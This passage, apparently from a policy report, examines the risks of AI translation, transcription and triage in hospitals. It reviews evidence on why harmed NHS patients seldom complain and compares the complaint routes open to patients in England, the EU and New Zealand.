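Elaine Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate on 647 sentences from the discharge instructions of 100 emergency department patients (*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, 2019). It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. The researchers judged that 28% of the inaccurate Spanish translations and 40% of the inaccurate Chinese ones could cause significant harm. These were about 2% of all the Spanish translations and 8% of all the Chinese ones.

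These rates are per sentence, but patients receive whole sets of instructions, which averaged about six and a half sentences each. If harmful errors were spread at random, about one Spanish set in seven and two Chinese sets in five would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult documents, so the true shares are probably somewhat lower.

Machine translation can be much less accurate in some languages than in others. Breena Taira and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, found that common phrases kept their meaning 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian. In one Armenian translation, advice to take ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an anti-tank missile. A patient would notice that something was wrong, but a translation that changes "twice a day" to "every two days" is more dangerous because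 it reads like normal medical advice.

Language models have narrowed the gap for some languages. In *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (2024), Ryan Brewster and colleagues found both tools comparable to professional translators in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, but worse in Haitian Creole. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, and the newer ones are probably more accurate, so the old error rates are a poor guide to today's tools. But the differences between languages give hospitals good reason to test each one separately.

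#### Accents and unusual speech

A spoken consultation adds another source of error, because the software has to recognise the words before it can translate them or put them in a note. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2020) compared five commercial systems on interviews with Black and White Americans. The systems got about 35 words per 100 wrong for Black speakers and 19 for White speakers. All the speakers spoke English, so a hospital that asks patients only for their preferred language wouldn't identify who was at greater risk of these errors.

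Transcription software can also invent speech. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence or false associations. Inventions were more common in recordings of people with aphasia and in recordings with more silence.

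Neither study tested current note-writing tools in a clinic, so the rates can't be applied directly to those tools. But they are a reason to investigate whether a triage robot would fail people with accents or poor hearing, as participants in the DAISY study feared. The risk also falls on the patients least able to correct a note. If a patient who can't read the note says "fifteen milligrams" and the software records "fifty", only the clinician can catch the error.

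A hospital can measure the problem by having staff check a sample of notes against the recordings, with separate results for patients with strong regional or foreign accents, patients with speech disorders and everyone else. The hospital needs patients' consent to keep those recordings, and some of the patients it most needs to study may refuse.

### Beyond translation

Even if a letter about an AI system is perfectly translated, the community receiving it might have rejected the system if given the choice. New Zealand's National AI and Algorithm Expert Advisory Group, which advises the public health service, discussed this problem in *HDC's Review of the Code of Health and Disability Consumers' Rights* (2024), its submission to the Health and Disability Commissioner's review of the country's code of patients' rights. The group objected that the consultation put AI under "minor and technical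 improvements".

The group says it repeatedly saw several problems during a year and a half of work. Low health literacy makes it hard to explain AI to patients, and suppliers may disclose little. Developers may not have trained or tested a tool on New Zealand data, so it may perform worse for disabled people and other groups. Such a tool may also not account for the needs, values and beliefs of Māori, the country's Indigenous people. The group treats this as a matter of patients' right to respect, separate from the tool's accuracy.

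The group concludes that many existing laws, codes and guidelines already protect patients, but that they are scattered and hard to navigate. It recommends reviewing how they fit together, particularly on collective consent, and suggests that transparency may have to become a legal duty. The claim that these already protect patients is only partly convincing, because the group includes charters and ethical guidelines, which a patient can't necessarily enforce against a hospital, let alone an overseas supplier. The group also ran out of time to answer the Commissioner's question about which laws should change.

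#### Who governs a group's data

Māori data sovereignty is the principle that Māori should govern data about Māori people, language, culture and resources. Other Indigenous peoples make similar claims. First Nations in Canada use the principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP). The New Zealand group lists the international CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) among the relevant frameworks.

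The argument for collective authority is that individual consent can't protect everyone the data describe. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 members of an iwi (a Māori tribe) let a company train a model on their health records. The company finds a high rate of addiction in the iwi, and insurers learn of it. This affects the other 1,700 members, though nobody asked for their consent. Removing the 300 names wouldn't help, because the harm comes from the finding about the group.

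Co-design means that patients or communities help to shape a system. It often consists of a few workshops held after the hospital has chosen the product, when participants can change only minor details, such as the colour of the consent screen, and have no say over the contract. They have authority only if the hospital agrees in writing, before it signs with a supplier, that a body chosen by the community can refuse the system. The agreement should also state what the body can refuse and what information it will receive.

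Refusing an AI tool can disadvantage patients. The New Zealand submission notes that AI could reduce some long-standing inequities, and that patients who decline it may have fewer options for care. A community body might also block a tool that many of its members want. The hospital can reduce this conflict by asking for separate decisions about using a tool in care and about using patients' data to train it. A community could then accept software that reads scans but refuse to let the supplier keep the images. The community body should publish its reasons and review each refusal after a fixed period, such as a year.

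### Cost, stereotypes and missing reviewers

Hospitals object that language rules are expensive and sometimes badly targeted. The American Hospital Association criticised the proposed Section 1557 rule for a blanket mandate covering 15 languages and asked for a more flexible standard. The final rule requires organisations to post and send out a notice telling patients that language help is free, in the 15 most common languages among people with limited English in their state. HHS supplies sample notices. Hospitals don't have to translate every document into all 15 languages.

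The association still has a point, because a state's list can omit a language that is common around one hospital. The rule partly deals with this by letting a hospital record a patient's language and send everything in that language instead. This option suits patients better, and AI translation makes it more affordable.

Human review remains the main expense. If a hospital discharges 20 patients a day who read another language, each with 400 words of instructions, a translator who checks 1,000 words an hour needs eight hours to review them all. If 300 of the 400 words are standard paragraphs that translators have already checked, only 2,000 new words remain, which take two hours. Rare languages will cost more per page, since a hospital may need an outside translator for a single letter.

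Rules about culture may also encourage staff to treat patients as examples of a group. A nurse who has learned that "Pacific families decide together" may bring relatives into a conversation that the patient wanted to keep private. Staff can avoid this by asking each patient whether to involve family. Similarly, under HHS's plan for its Office of Global Affairs, staff should not assume a person's language from race, colour, national origin or disability.

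A proposed US hospital rule shows how a legal duty can accommodate culture without making staff decide what a family's culture requires. National Law Review's *CMS Wants to End Certain COVID Requirements* (2026) reports that hospitals providing maternity care would need policies to support families who ask for birth tissue, such as the placenta, for cultural, religious or personal reasons. Any family could ask. Duties based on individual requests are probably also legally safer in the United States, because the July change to Title VI removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race or national origin to reach groups they were not serving adequately.

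Asking individual patients can't replace a collective decision about data, however. A Māori patient can tell a hospital whether she wants her sister present, but she can't consent to the use of data on behalf of her iwi (tribe).

The hardest objection to a strict rule is that a patient may be ready to go home at midnight, when no qualified translator is available. A Cantonese-speaking father could be sent home with English instructions he can't read because the Chinese version might contain an error. In its letter on language access, the HHS civil rights office accepts that staff may use machine translation first in an emergency, as long as a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable. Its example is a paramedic treating someone urgently. A midnight discharge is less urgent, so a hospital can't be sure that the exception applies.

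For such discharges, withholding the translation is usually the worse choice if the hospital can limit the damage from an error. An interpreter on the phone can go through the doses and warning signs while the father follows the translated text. A translator then checks the text the next day, and the hospital calls the father if it was wrong. The exception should be narrow, and the hospital should count how often it is used. If half of all translations go out before a translator has checked them, the hospital needs more translators.

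### A requirement an inspector could check

Communication that fits a patient's language and culture could be required by law, by a funding contract or through accreditation, in which an outside body assesses a hospital against published standards. Accreditation is a promising option. Pripkó (2026), in *Communication in healthcare quality management frameworks*, compared six international frameworks and found that accreditation schemes had the most explicit rules on communication with patients and on complaints. The study examined only documents, so it doesn't show that accredited hospitals communicate better.

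The sample below is for a hospital that uses AI to translate, write notes or rank patients. The numbers are starting points that a regulator would need to adjust after a trial.

1. **Asking.** Staff ask every patient which language they prefer to speak and to read, what format they need and whom they want involved in decisions. In a random sample of 50 files, at least 47 contain the patient's answers.
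2. **Review.** A qualified translator compares each AI translation of discharge instructions, consent forms, medication advice, coverage decisions and replies to complaints with the original before the patient receives it. The file shows the translator's name, the time and any corrections.
3. **Exception.** If no translator is available and waiting would harm the patient or delay their discharge by more than two hours, staff may provide an unreviewed translation. They label it as unreviewed in the patient's language, and an interpreter explains the doses and warning signs. A translator checks the text within 24 hours, and staff contact the patient the same day about any error that could cause harm.
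4. **Testing by language.** Before first use, after each major update and at least once a year, bilingual clinicians check 500 translated sentences in each language. If more than five contain an error that could cause serious harm, the hospital may not use the exception in that language.
5. **Understanding.** Each year, staff ask 20 patients in each of the hospital's five most common languages other than its main one to explain their instructions. At least 18 in each language can state which medicines to take and when to seek help.
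6. **Speech.** Every three months, staff compare 100 AI-written notes with the recordings, with the patients' consent. At least half come from patients with a speech disorder or an accent that the tool may handle badly. The hospital publishes the error rates for these patients and for others.
7. **Authority.** Before the hospital signs a contract that lets a supplier reuse an Indigenous community's data, a body chosen by that community gives a written decision. If it refuses, the contract prohibits the reuse.
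8. **Complaints.** Patients can complain in any language, by speech or in writing, and receive the answer in the same language. The hospital keeps the complaint, the answer and the AI output concerned for at least three years after it closes the case.

The version of Google Translate tested in the 2019 study would have failed the standard in clause 4 in both languages. It produced about 12 potentially harmful sentences per 500 in Spanish and about 39 per 500 in Chinese.

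An inspector could test the review in clause 2 by planting an error, such as a tenfold dose, in each of ten fictional discharge letters. The inspector could also submit the same letters at the end of a night shift to see whether tired translators miss more of the errors.

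## Why do so few harmed patients complain?

Being able to complain in any language only helps patients who decide to complain, and most harmed patients never do. *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care, or the lack of access to care* (Crocker, Cromwell and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 10,064 adults in Great Britain between November 2021 and May 2022. Of those surveyed, 9.7% said the NHS had harmed them physically or emotionally in the previous three years: 6.2% attributed the harm to treatment or care, and 3.5% to not being able to get care.

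Similar surveys found lower rates, 4.8% in 2001 and 2.5% in 2013, but they had no specific questions about emotional harm or lack of access. The new survey also covered the pandemic, when care was harder to get. Because people judged for themselves whether the NHS had harmed them, the figure includes complications that nobody could have prevented and leaves out harm that patients never noticed.

### From harm to complaint

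| What people did | Number | Share of those harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported harm in the survey | 988 | 100% |
| Discussed it with the provider that caused the harm | 312 | 32% |
| Made a formal complaint | 168 | 17% |
| Made a legal claim for money | 20 | 2% |

People could take more than one of these steps. Of those who complained, 63% thought that the NHS had not handled the complaint well.

Nearly twice as many people spoke to the provider as complained formally, and 343 went to their GP. A hospital that counts only formal complaints therefore misses most of the warnings that patients give its staff.

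A second poll found even fewer complaints, though it asked about poor care, which is broader than harm. *A pain to complain* (2025), by Healthwatch England, the body that represents patients' views, reports that 9% of people who had poor NHS care made a formal complaint and 56% took no action. Healthwatch's comparison, carried by the trade magazine HSJ, put formal complaints at 39% in 2014. Yet Local Government Lawyer reports that the NHS now receives more than 256,000 written complaints a year, almost double the number a decade ago. That rise is hard to reconcile with a fall in the share of people who complain unless poor care has become much more common or the polls behind the 39% and 9% figures counted different things, so the 9% is better evidence than the fall.

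### What harmed patients want

Crocker and colleagues asked the 988 people what they had wanted from the provider. The most common answer was treatment or care to put the harm right (44%), followed by an explanation (35%), access to treatment that the NHS had refused (30%) and an apology (27%). Only 21% wanted an investigation, 10% disciplinary action and 9% money.

A formal complaint is a slow way to get most of these things. Healthwatch England found that integrated care boards, the regional bodies that plan NHS services, took an average of 54 working days to answer complaints, with averages ranging from 18 to 114 days. If triage software has ranked a referral too low, the patient needs someone to reread the letter within the week, which a nurse could do after a phone call. An explanation takes longer, because somebody has to find out what the software did.

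About 85 people wanted money but only 20 made a legal claim, so the number of claims is a poor guide to how many people wanted money. The most common reason for not taking legal action was not wanting to make a claim against the NHS (22%).

### Why people hold back

The same research team then interviewed 49 people, 42 who had been harmed themselves and seven relatives or friends. *What do people do in the aftermath of healthcare-related harm?* (Thana, Crocker and colleagues, 2025) compares the 29 who took no formal action with the 20 who complained or took legal action. People with unresolved problems may have been more willing to be interviewed, so the study is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common each reason is.

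Some people didn't know how to complain, struggled with the forms, spoke limited English or were still too ill. Several didn't know whether their harm was serious enough to count, especially those who had moved to Britain from other countries. Others couldn't work out where to send a complaint when their care had involved both a hospital and community services. Hospitals in England have a Patient Advice and Liaison Service (PALS) to help with such questions, but interviewees found its opening hours short and its answers often unhelpful. In the survey, about half of those who had contacted PALS found it helpful.

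Many harmed patients could have complained but decided against it. They expected nobody to believe them, feared that staff would label them as troublesome, or felt indebted to the NHS. A few said a health professional had pressed them to drop the matter. In Healthwatch England's poll, 34% of those who didn't complain thought the NHS wouldn't use the complaint to improve services. Healthwatch Coventry's *NHS complaints system lets people down, new research warns* (2025) adds that 20% were scared complaining would affect their treatment.

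Most interviewees had first raised the problem informally, and few got an adequate explanation. Those who eventually complained usually knew more about their rights and had support from family or friends, but they also needed something to prompt them, often anger at a dismissive answer or an apology that seemed insincere. It could take months or years to reach that point.

A low number of complaints can therefore mean that staff deal with problems well or that patients have given up. To find out which, a hospital could phone a random sample of recent patients, ask whether anything went wrong and check whether those who say yes got an explanation and the care they needed. Their answers would measure success better than a rise or fall in complaints.

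### Who complains least

The evidence on age conflicts. Crocker and colleagues found that people aged 65 and over were less likely than younger adults to take formal action after harm. But Gosschalk, Prescott-Smith and colleagues (2023) surveyed 7,540 UK adults for *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO): Complaints Research* and found that young people complained least. Among those unhappy with a service, 73% of people aged 18 to 29 had not complained, compared with 56% of those in their sixties. The first survey is the better guide for health care, because the second covered public services in general. Older people may be more reluctant to complain about the NHS than about other services.

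Poorer people seem less willing to complain. PHSO's 2022 survey, *Older generations most likely to use the NHS but least likely to complain if unhappy*, found that 31% of people earning under £14,000 a year were willing to complain about the NHS, compared with 39% of those earning between £41,000 and £55,000. Fear may be part of the reason. Gosschalk and colleagues found that, among people who hadn't complained, 38% of those in households with under £20,000 a year were worried about how complaining would affect future services, twice the share in households with £60,000 or more. The figure was 43% for people in the lower-income group who also had a disability or long-term illness.

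Disabled people complain more than others, but they also report more harm. A third of people who couldn't work because of disability or long-term illness reported harm by the NHS, more than three times the overall rate. A hospital that gets many complaints from disabled patients therefore can't assume that they find it easy to complain.

The results on ethnicity are also mixed. Among people who were unhappy with a public service, those from ethnic minorities were slightly more likely than White people to have complained (40% compared with 34%), but less likely to feel that they had a right to (84% compared with 94%). Crocker and colleagues had too few participants from some minorities to analyse their responses to harm separately. Some of Thana and colleagues' interviewees from ethnic minorities said that relatives were uncomfortable challenging doctors, which reinforced the interviewees'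 own silence.

Evidence on language is the thinnest. The interviews identify limited English as a barrier, but Crocker and colleagues didn't break down their results by language, and people who speak little English are probably less likely to take part in a phone survey. Healthwatch England wants NHS bodies to record complainants' gender, ethnicity and disability. NHS bodies should also record language and the need for an interpreter.

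### What changes when AI is involved

In the British survey, which didn't cover AI, the odds of taking formal action were about two and a half times as high among people harmed by treatment as among those harmed by a lack of access. Triage software can cause the second kind of harm by ranking a referral too low, which leaves the patient waiting. People harmed by a lack of access were more likely than others to seek help from professionals, so a second letter from a GP asking why a patient is still waiting may be a more common sign of a wrong ranking than a complaint.

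AI also makes it harder for patients to complain about the right thing, because they may not know it was involved. In a hypothetical case where AI contributed to all 988 harms in the survey and 20% of the patients knew this, only about 34 of the 168 complaints would come from people who could mention the software. If 5% knew, about eight would. These estimates assume that knowing about the AI does not affect whether patients complain.

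Even those 34 might blame the wrong cause. A patient whose scan report carries a radiologist's signature can't tell whether the radiologist missed the tumour, or the software missed it and the radiologist agreed. The complaint will probably name the radiologist. If the hospital asks only the radiologist to respond, it may attribute the error to the radiologist alone and leave the software unchanged.

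The hospital can avoid both problems by checking whether AI was involved each time it gets a complaint. It would then find the software's part in all 168 cases, no matter how few patients knew about it, as long as it still had the logs. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this, because some people take years to complain.

Patients also tend to complain about what they can see. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* (Koh, Wong and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,816 complaints to seven public clinics in Singapore, about one for every 930 visits. Of these, 46% were about processes such as waiting and access to care, and only 6% were about safety, including errors. The hoarse man's complaint about his wait would have been classed as a process complaint, and nobody would think to look for a software fault there.

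#### Harm that complaints can't show

Complaints may even hide harm that is visible only in data about groups. In the earlier hypothetical hospital, triage software made 120 errors among 2,000 patients who needed an interpreter and 480 among 18,000 others. Suppose that every error harms someone who notices, and that 17% of those harmed in the larger group complain, but only 8.5% of those harmed who need an interpreter.

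The hospital would get about 82 complaints from the larger group, or 4.5 for every 1,000 patients, and about ten from the patients who need an interpreter, or 5 for every 1,000. Because these rates are almost the same, a manager who relied on complaints would see no reason to investigate, even though the software is more than twice as likely to fail patients who need an interpreter.

### Eight tests for a complaints process

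Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, lists seven criteria for effective complaints processes outside the courts and an eighth for those that an organisation runs itself. The principles aren't legally binding and don't mention AI. The tests in the table are one way to apply the criteria to a hospital, and the numbers are starting points.

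| Criterion | Test for a health service |
|---|---|
| **Legitimate:** users trust the process, and someone answers for its fairness | Nobody who bought, supervised or relied on the AI tool in the case decides the complaint |
| **Accessible:** the people it is for know about it, and those who face barriers get help | Of 100 recent patients chosen at random, 80 can name a way to complain, and so can 80 of another 100 who need an interpreter |
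| **Predictable:** the steps, likely timing and possible outcomes are clear | Every patient gets a date for each stage at the start, and the hospital meets nine in ten of these dates |
| **Equitable:** users can get the information and advice they need to take part on fair terms | Before the decision, the patient receives the AI's output, a record of what the reviewer did with it, and the offer of an independent adviser |
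| **Transparent:** users hear about progress, and the public can see how well the process works | The hospital publishes its response times, the number of complaints that involved AI and the number it had to reopen |
| **Rights-compatible:** outcomes respect human rights | No settlement makes the patient give up necessary care or the right to speak to a regulator |
| **Source of learning:** the organisation uses complaints to prevent further harm | After each justified complaint about an AI output, staff search for other patients with the same fault and contact them |
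| **Based on dialogue:** users help to shape the process, and the parties try to settle matters by talking | Staff offer a conversation within five working days, and harmed patients who never complained help to review the process each year |

The test of accessibility matters most because it includes people who have never complained. Healthwatch England recommends surveying patients after the NHS closes their complaints. Such a survey is useful, particularly because 56% of those who complained formally were dissatisfied with both the process and the outcome. But if only 17% of harmed people complain, it can't reach the other 83%.

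A hospital could pass all eight tests and still receive no complaints from patients who don't know they were harmed. Crocker and colleagues suggest that services may have to identify harmed people and offer them support. For AI, this means staff who find a fault in a tool should trace the patients it affected and tell them.

### Complaints written with AI

Patients increasingly use AI to write their complaints, according to leaders of NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) interviewed for *Learning from complaints* (2026). The report is by PHSO, the ombudsman that reviews unresolved complaints about the NHS in England. All the leaders interviewed said that the total number of complaints was rising, and some said it had doubled.

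GP practices report the change too. LBC's *GPs receiving 20-page complaints from patients ‘generated by AI’* describes a poll of almost 160 practice managers by the Medical Protection Society, which advises doctors on legal matters. Only 7% said they had never come across an AI-generated complaint, and 45% said such complaints were adding to workloads and harming morale. These figures are based on managers' impressions, and staff can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a letter.

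AI-generated complaints do create extra work. HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* describes letters of dozens of pages with faulty legal arguments and invented information. Rebecca Hilsenrath, PHSO's chief executive, told MPs on the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee (*The work and performance of the PHSO*, 2026) that a caseworker who rejects a complaint may get a 20-page challenge half an hour later, often citing irrelevant law. She also said that AI adds real value in helping people to complain.

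More complaints aren't necessarily a sign of misuse. In the British survey, 820 of the 988 harmed people made no formal complaint. If AI led one in five of them to complain, complaints would nearly double, and all the new ones would come from people who reported harm. PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) lists AI as one likely cause of rising demand, along with pressure on services and greater public awareness, but says the causes remain poorly understood. It also reports that PHSO fully or partly upheld 75% of complaints in 2024–25. Many complaints therefore have substance, but that rate can't be applied to every AI-written letter because PHSO doesn't investigate them all.

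AI is most useful to people who know what happened but can't put their complaint into writing. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* says AI can help vulnerable people to write complaints and can make those complaints clearer. It could also help patients who speak limited English or have little energy. It does much less for patients who stay silent because they fear worse treatment or expect the NHS to ignore them, which are two of the most common reasons.

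Stockport NHS Foundation Trust says it won't treat a complaint differently because the patient used AI, but recommends a simple account of what happened. Mid Cheshire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust warns that it may ask patients to resubmit an AI-written complaint. Stockport's policy is better, because a patient who needed AI to write the first letter may not manage a second one without it. Other public bodies are considering word limits or template forms, according to TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. A short form would suit many patients if they could also complain by phone.

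When a letter is hard to follow, staff can phone the patient, with an interpreter if necessary, and ask what happened, how it affected them and what they want now. The call may well take less time than checking 20 pages of legal argument, and it gives the patient the conversation that many of Thana and colleagues' interviewees had wanted from the start.

Hospitals could also use AI to sort the letters. In the Singapore study, language models identified the broad subject of a complaint with 84% to 88% accuracy, but their severity ratings often differed from those of human reviewers. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. A hospital can use AI to send each letter to the right department, but a person should decide how urgent the letter is until the hospital has tested its own tool on past complaints.

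## Where can a patient complain about an AI system?

A patient in England can take a complaint about AI to at least five kinds of body. None can both remedy the patient's harm and make the manufacturer correct the software. The European Union has a sixth kind, the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. The examples in the table are English, except for the last.

| Body | What it can do | What it can't do |
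|---|---|---|
| Health service, such as a hospital or GP practice | Explain, apologise, correct the record, arrange care, change how staff use the tool | Change a supplier's model |
| Ombudsman (Public Service Ombudsman) | Recommend an apology, repayment of costs, a new look at a decision or a better service | Award compensation as a court can |
| Professional regulator, such as the General Medical Council for doctors | Restrict or end a professional's right to practise | Put the harm right, or discipline a software company |
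| Device regulator (MHRA) | Warn users, restrict a product or order its withdrawal | Settle one patient's case |
| Data protection authority (Information Commission) | Get inaccurate data corrected or a patient's data released | Decide whether the care was good enough |
| AI market surveillance authority (EU only) | Investigate a system and order its correction or withdrawal | Give the complainant a remedy |

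The health service is usually the best place to start, because it can still change the patient's care and it normally chose the tool. In January 2026, health minister Zubir Ahmed said in a written answer that NHS organisations decide locally which AI tools to adopt (Parallel Parliament's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2026)). A hospital therefore can't tell a patient to complain to the government instead.

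### Complaining to the NHS

The *Local Authority Social Services and National Health Service Complaints (England) Regulations 2009* cover NHS organisations, as well as GPs, dentists and private companies when they provide NHS care. They do not cover a scan that the patient pays for privately. Patients can complain orally, in writing or electronically, and a relative can complain on behalf of a patient who has died or who asks them to.

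A patient has 12 months to complain, starting from the event or from when they learned of it, whichever is later. The second date matters for AI errors, which may go unnoticed for a long time. A hospital can accept a complaint after the deadline if the patient had good reasons for the delay and a fair investigation is still possible. A fair investigation may not be possible if the hospital has already deleted the AI system's logs.

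Staff must acknowledge the complaint within three working days and offer to discuss how they will handle it and how long this will take. In their final reply, they must explain how they considered the complaint, what they concluded and what they will do about it. If the patient has had no reply after six months, the hospital must write to explain why, but the regulations set no deadline for the final reply.

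When a complaint concerns two NHS providers, they must agree which will take the lead, share relevant information and give the patient a coordinated response. This would help the man with the hoarse voice if his GP and the hospital blamed each other for the low ranking of his referral. But the duty binds only "responsible bodies", and a company that only sells software isn't one. The hospital can ask the manufacturer why the model ranked the referral so low, but it can insist on an answer only if a contract entitles it to one. A company that itself reads scans for the NHS probably provides health care, and so has to handle complaints.

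The regulations also make AI complaints hard to count. Providers must record the subject and outcome of each complaint, but not whether AI was involved. They don't have to apply the regulations to a spoken complaint that they settle to the patient's satisfaction by the next working day. This exemption is sensible for complaints about a cold meal or a rude receptionist, but if a practice corrects ten AI-written notes after complaints like these, it may have no record that the same tool made all ten mistakes.

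### What the ombudsman adds

A patient who is unhappy with the NHS's final reply can complain to the Public Service Ombudsman, which was called the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) until 1 October 2026. Its powers did not change with its name, according to *A new name for a new chapter* (Public Service Ombudsman, 2026).

The ombudsman is independent of the hospital and can examine how staff used an AI output. If it finds a mistake that harmed the patient, it can recommend an apology, repayment of money the patient lost or a change in procedure. It can't force a hospital to change its policies or replace the hospital's decision with its own, according to the Public Service Ombudsman's *What we can and can't help with*. If a hospital wrongly ranked a patient's referral, the ombudsman could ask the hospital to review the ranking, but the patient would probably have had the appointment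 by then.

A patient who waits for the hospital's reply can miss the ombudsman's one-year limit, because that limit starts when the patient learns of the problem. Suppose a patient learns of an error on 1 March and complains to the hospital nine months later, well within the hospital's limit. If the hospital takes six months to answer, the patient will reach the ombudsman three months late. The ombudsman can make an exception, but the patient has to ask for it.

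The ombudsman may also decline a case if the patient could get what they want through the courts. AvMA's *Independent review by the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO)*, a guide from a charity for people harmed by medical treatment, adds that the ombudsman drops complaints with relatively limited impact if it can't resolve them quickly. It still logs them and may raise a pattern with the organisation.

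Patients whose cases are accepted may wait a long time for a caseworker. At the end of March 2026, 3,428 complaints were in the queue (Parallel Parliament, *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman*, 2026). The ombudsman forecast that, without action, the queue would exceed 5,500 in 2026–27 and the wait would exceed 12 months (Beyond the Vote, 2026). A manufacturer could update its model several times in that period, so even a good investigation might end with recommendations about software that the hospital no longer uses.

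### Reports about products and professionals

Anyone can use the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme to report a suspected problem with a medicine or medical device, including software that counts as a device. A Yellow Card is an incident report, not a complaint. The MHRA looks for signs that a product is unsafe, and a report can help even if it is inconclusive on its own. For example, three hospitals might each report one missed fracture. Each could be bad luck, but together they could point to a software fault if all three hospitals use the same version of the same software.

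The Yellow Card scheme is meant to make products safer, so it doesn't resolve the patient's own case. The MHRA does not judge whether a radiologist should have spotted the fracture, and it can't order the hospital to apologise, treat the patient or pay compensation. A patient who sends only a Yellow Card may therefore wait for an answer that no one is obliged to give.

Patients rarely know an AI product's name, let alone its version, and a report that "the computer missed my fracture" is hard to use without those details. Whenever a complaint points to a fault in a device, the hospital should send its own report with the product's name and version, and tell the patient it has done so.

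A professional regulator considers whether someone is fit to practise. Complaining to one is the right route if a doctor signs hundreds of AI-written notes without reading them. It is a poor route if a nurse had only 29 seconds to review each referral, because the regulator can restrict the nurse's practice but can't hire four more reviewers.

### The new duty to handle data complaints

Since 19 June 2026, every organisation that decides how to use personal data (a "controller") has had a legal duty to handle complaints about that use. The duty comes from section 103 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*. The controller must make it easy to complain, for example with an electronic form, and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. It must then, without undue delay, make appropriate enquiries, keep the person informed and tell them the outcome.

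Patients don't have to use a special form or address. ICO's *How do we prepare to handle data protection complaints?* explains that they can complain to any employee, and that a hospital can deal with data complaints through its existing process. If a complaint also raises other problems and the hospital can resolve the data problem first, it must do so without waiting to finish the rest. For example, it should not leave a complaint about a wrong note unresolved for six months while it investigates a delayed operation.

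This route also covers more of the supply chain than an NHS complaint does. A company that handles patient data on a hospital's behalf is a "processor", and the ICO expects it to pass complaints to the hospital and provide the information needed to investigate them. The supplier of a note-writing tool will often be a processor.

A patient who is still dissatisfied can complain to the Information Commission, the ICO's successor, which has to investigate only "to the extent appropriate". Under the ICO's *Data protection framework*, staff record some complaints without investigating further, and give priority to those that involve serious harm, many people, or data that people have no practical choice but to provide, as is often the case with health data. Open Rights Group's *ORG response to Consultation on the ICO’s approach* criticised phrases in the draft such as "high level of harm" as vague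 and arbitrary. The final version kept that phrase, so a patient can't easily predict whether anyone will investigate. But the regulator needs some way to choose, since the ICO received 42,881 data protection complaints in 2024/25, about 8% more than the year before.

The ICO also plans to count complaints about each organisation and may look more closely at any organisation that passes a threshold. It said it was still developing this approach and had not set a final threshold, while Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework* gives the figure as twelve complaints in a month. That threshold could identify a hospital with a bad tool, but it might miss a bad tool that many small organisations use. If 60 GP practices have the same note-writing software and each attracts one complaint a month, the ICO will receive 60 complaints and no practice will come near the threshold.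 Counting complaints by product as well would solve this, if the complaint form has a field for the product's name.

The main weakness of the data route is that it covers only whether a hospital's data about a patient are accurate and whether the hospital used them lawfully. A scan report that says "no abnormality seen" may accurately record what the radiologist thought, even if the radiologist was wrong.

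### Article 85 of the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has infringed the Act. They don't have to be a patient or have suffered harm, so a charity or a nurse can complain too. The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and handle it under its own procedures. The article applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*.

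The article gives the complainant no right to an investigation, a decision or a remedy. Lawmakers explain why in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, which states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems. This is a fair reason not to create another compensation system, but it doesn't explain why the authority doesn't even have to report its findings.

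EU data protection law gives patients stronger rights when they complain. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority must handle a complaint and tell the person about its progress or outcome. If the authority doesn't update them within three months, they can take it to court. They can also sue the organisation for compensation. A patient with a plausible data complaint should normally make it alongside any other complaint, because the authority has to respond.

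Article 85 is weaker still because, as of December 2026, most of the duties that matter to patients do not yet apply. These include the duties in Article 26, so a hospital that gives its reviewers too little support does not infringe that article. A patient could still complain about a practice that the Act already prohibits, or about a chatbot that hides that it is AI.

Patients also have to find the right authority. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints only about systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly. These are mainly systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms or search engines. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the first group excludes products such as medical devices, and that national authorities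 handle complaints about other systems. For a medical device, this will by default be the authority that already enforces device law.

People who use the Commission's tool have to give their names, and they receive a reference number. The AI Office may forward a complaint to a national authority if the person who made it consents, but it doesn't have to.

### New Zealand's duty on every provider

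New Zealand's approach is based on the patient's rights rather than the type of product. Its Code of Health and Disability Services Consumers' Rights, in force since 1996, applies to both public and private providers. The Code doesn't mention AI, but several of its ten rights are relevant to problems that AI creates.

Right 1 entitles patients to services that take account of the needs, values and beliefs of different cultural, religious, social and ethnic groups, including Māori. Right 5 requires providers to communicate in a form, language and manner the patient can understand, with a competent interpreter where necessary and reasonably practicable. A patient could therefore complain that a clinic sent a machine translation they could not understand. They would not have to prove discrimination, as they would under the US Section 1557 grievance procedure.

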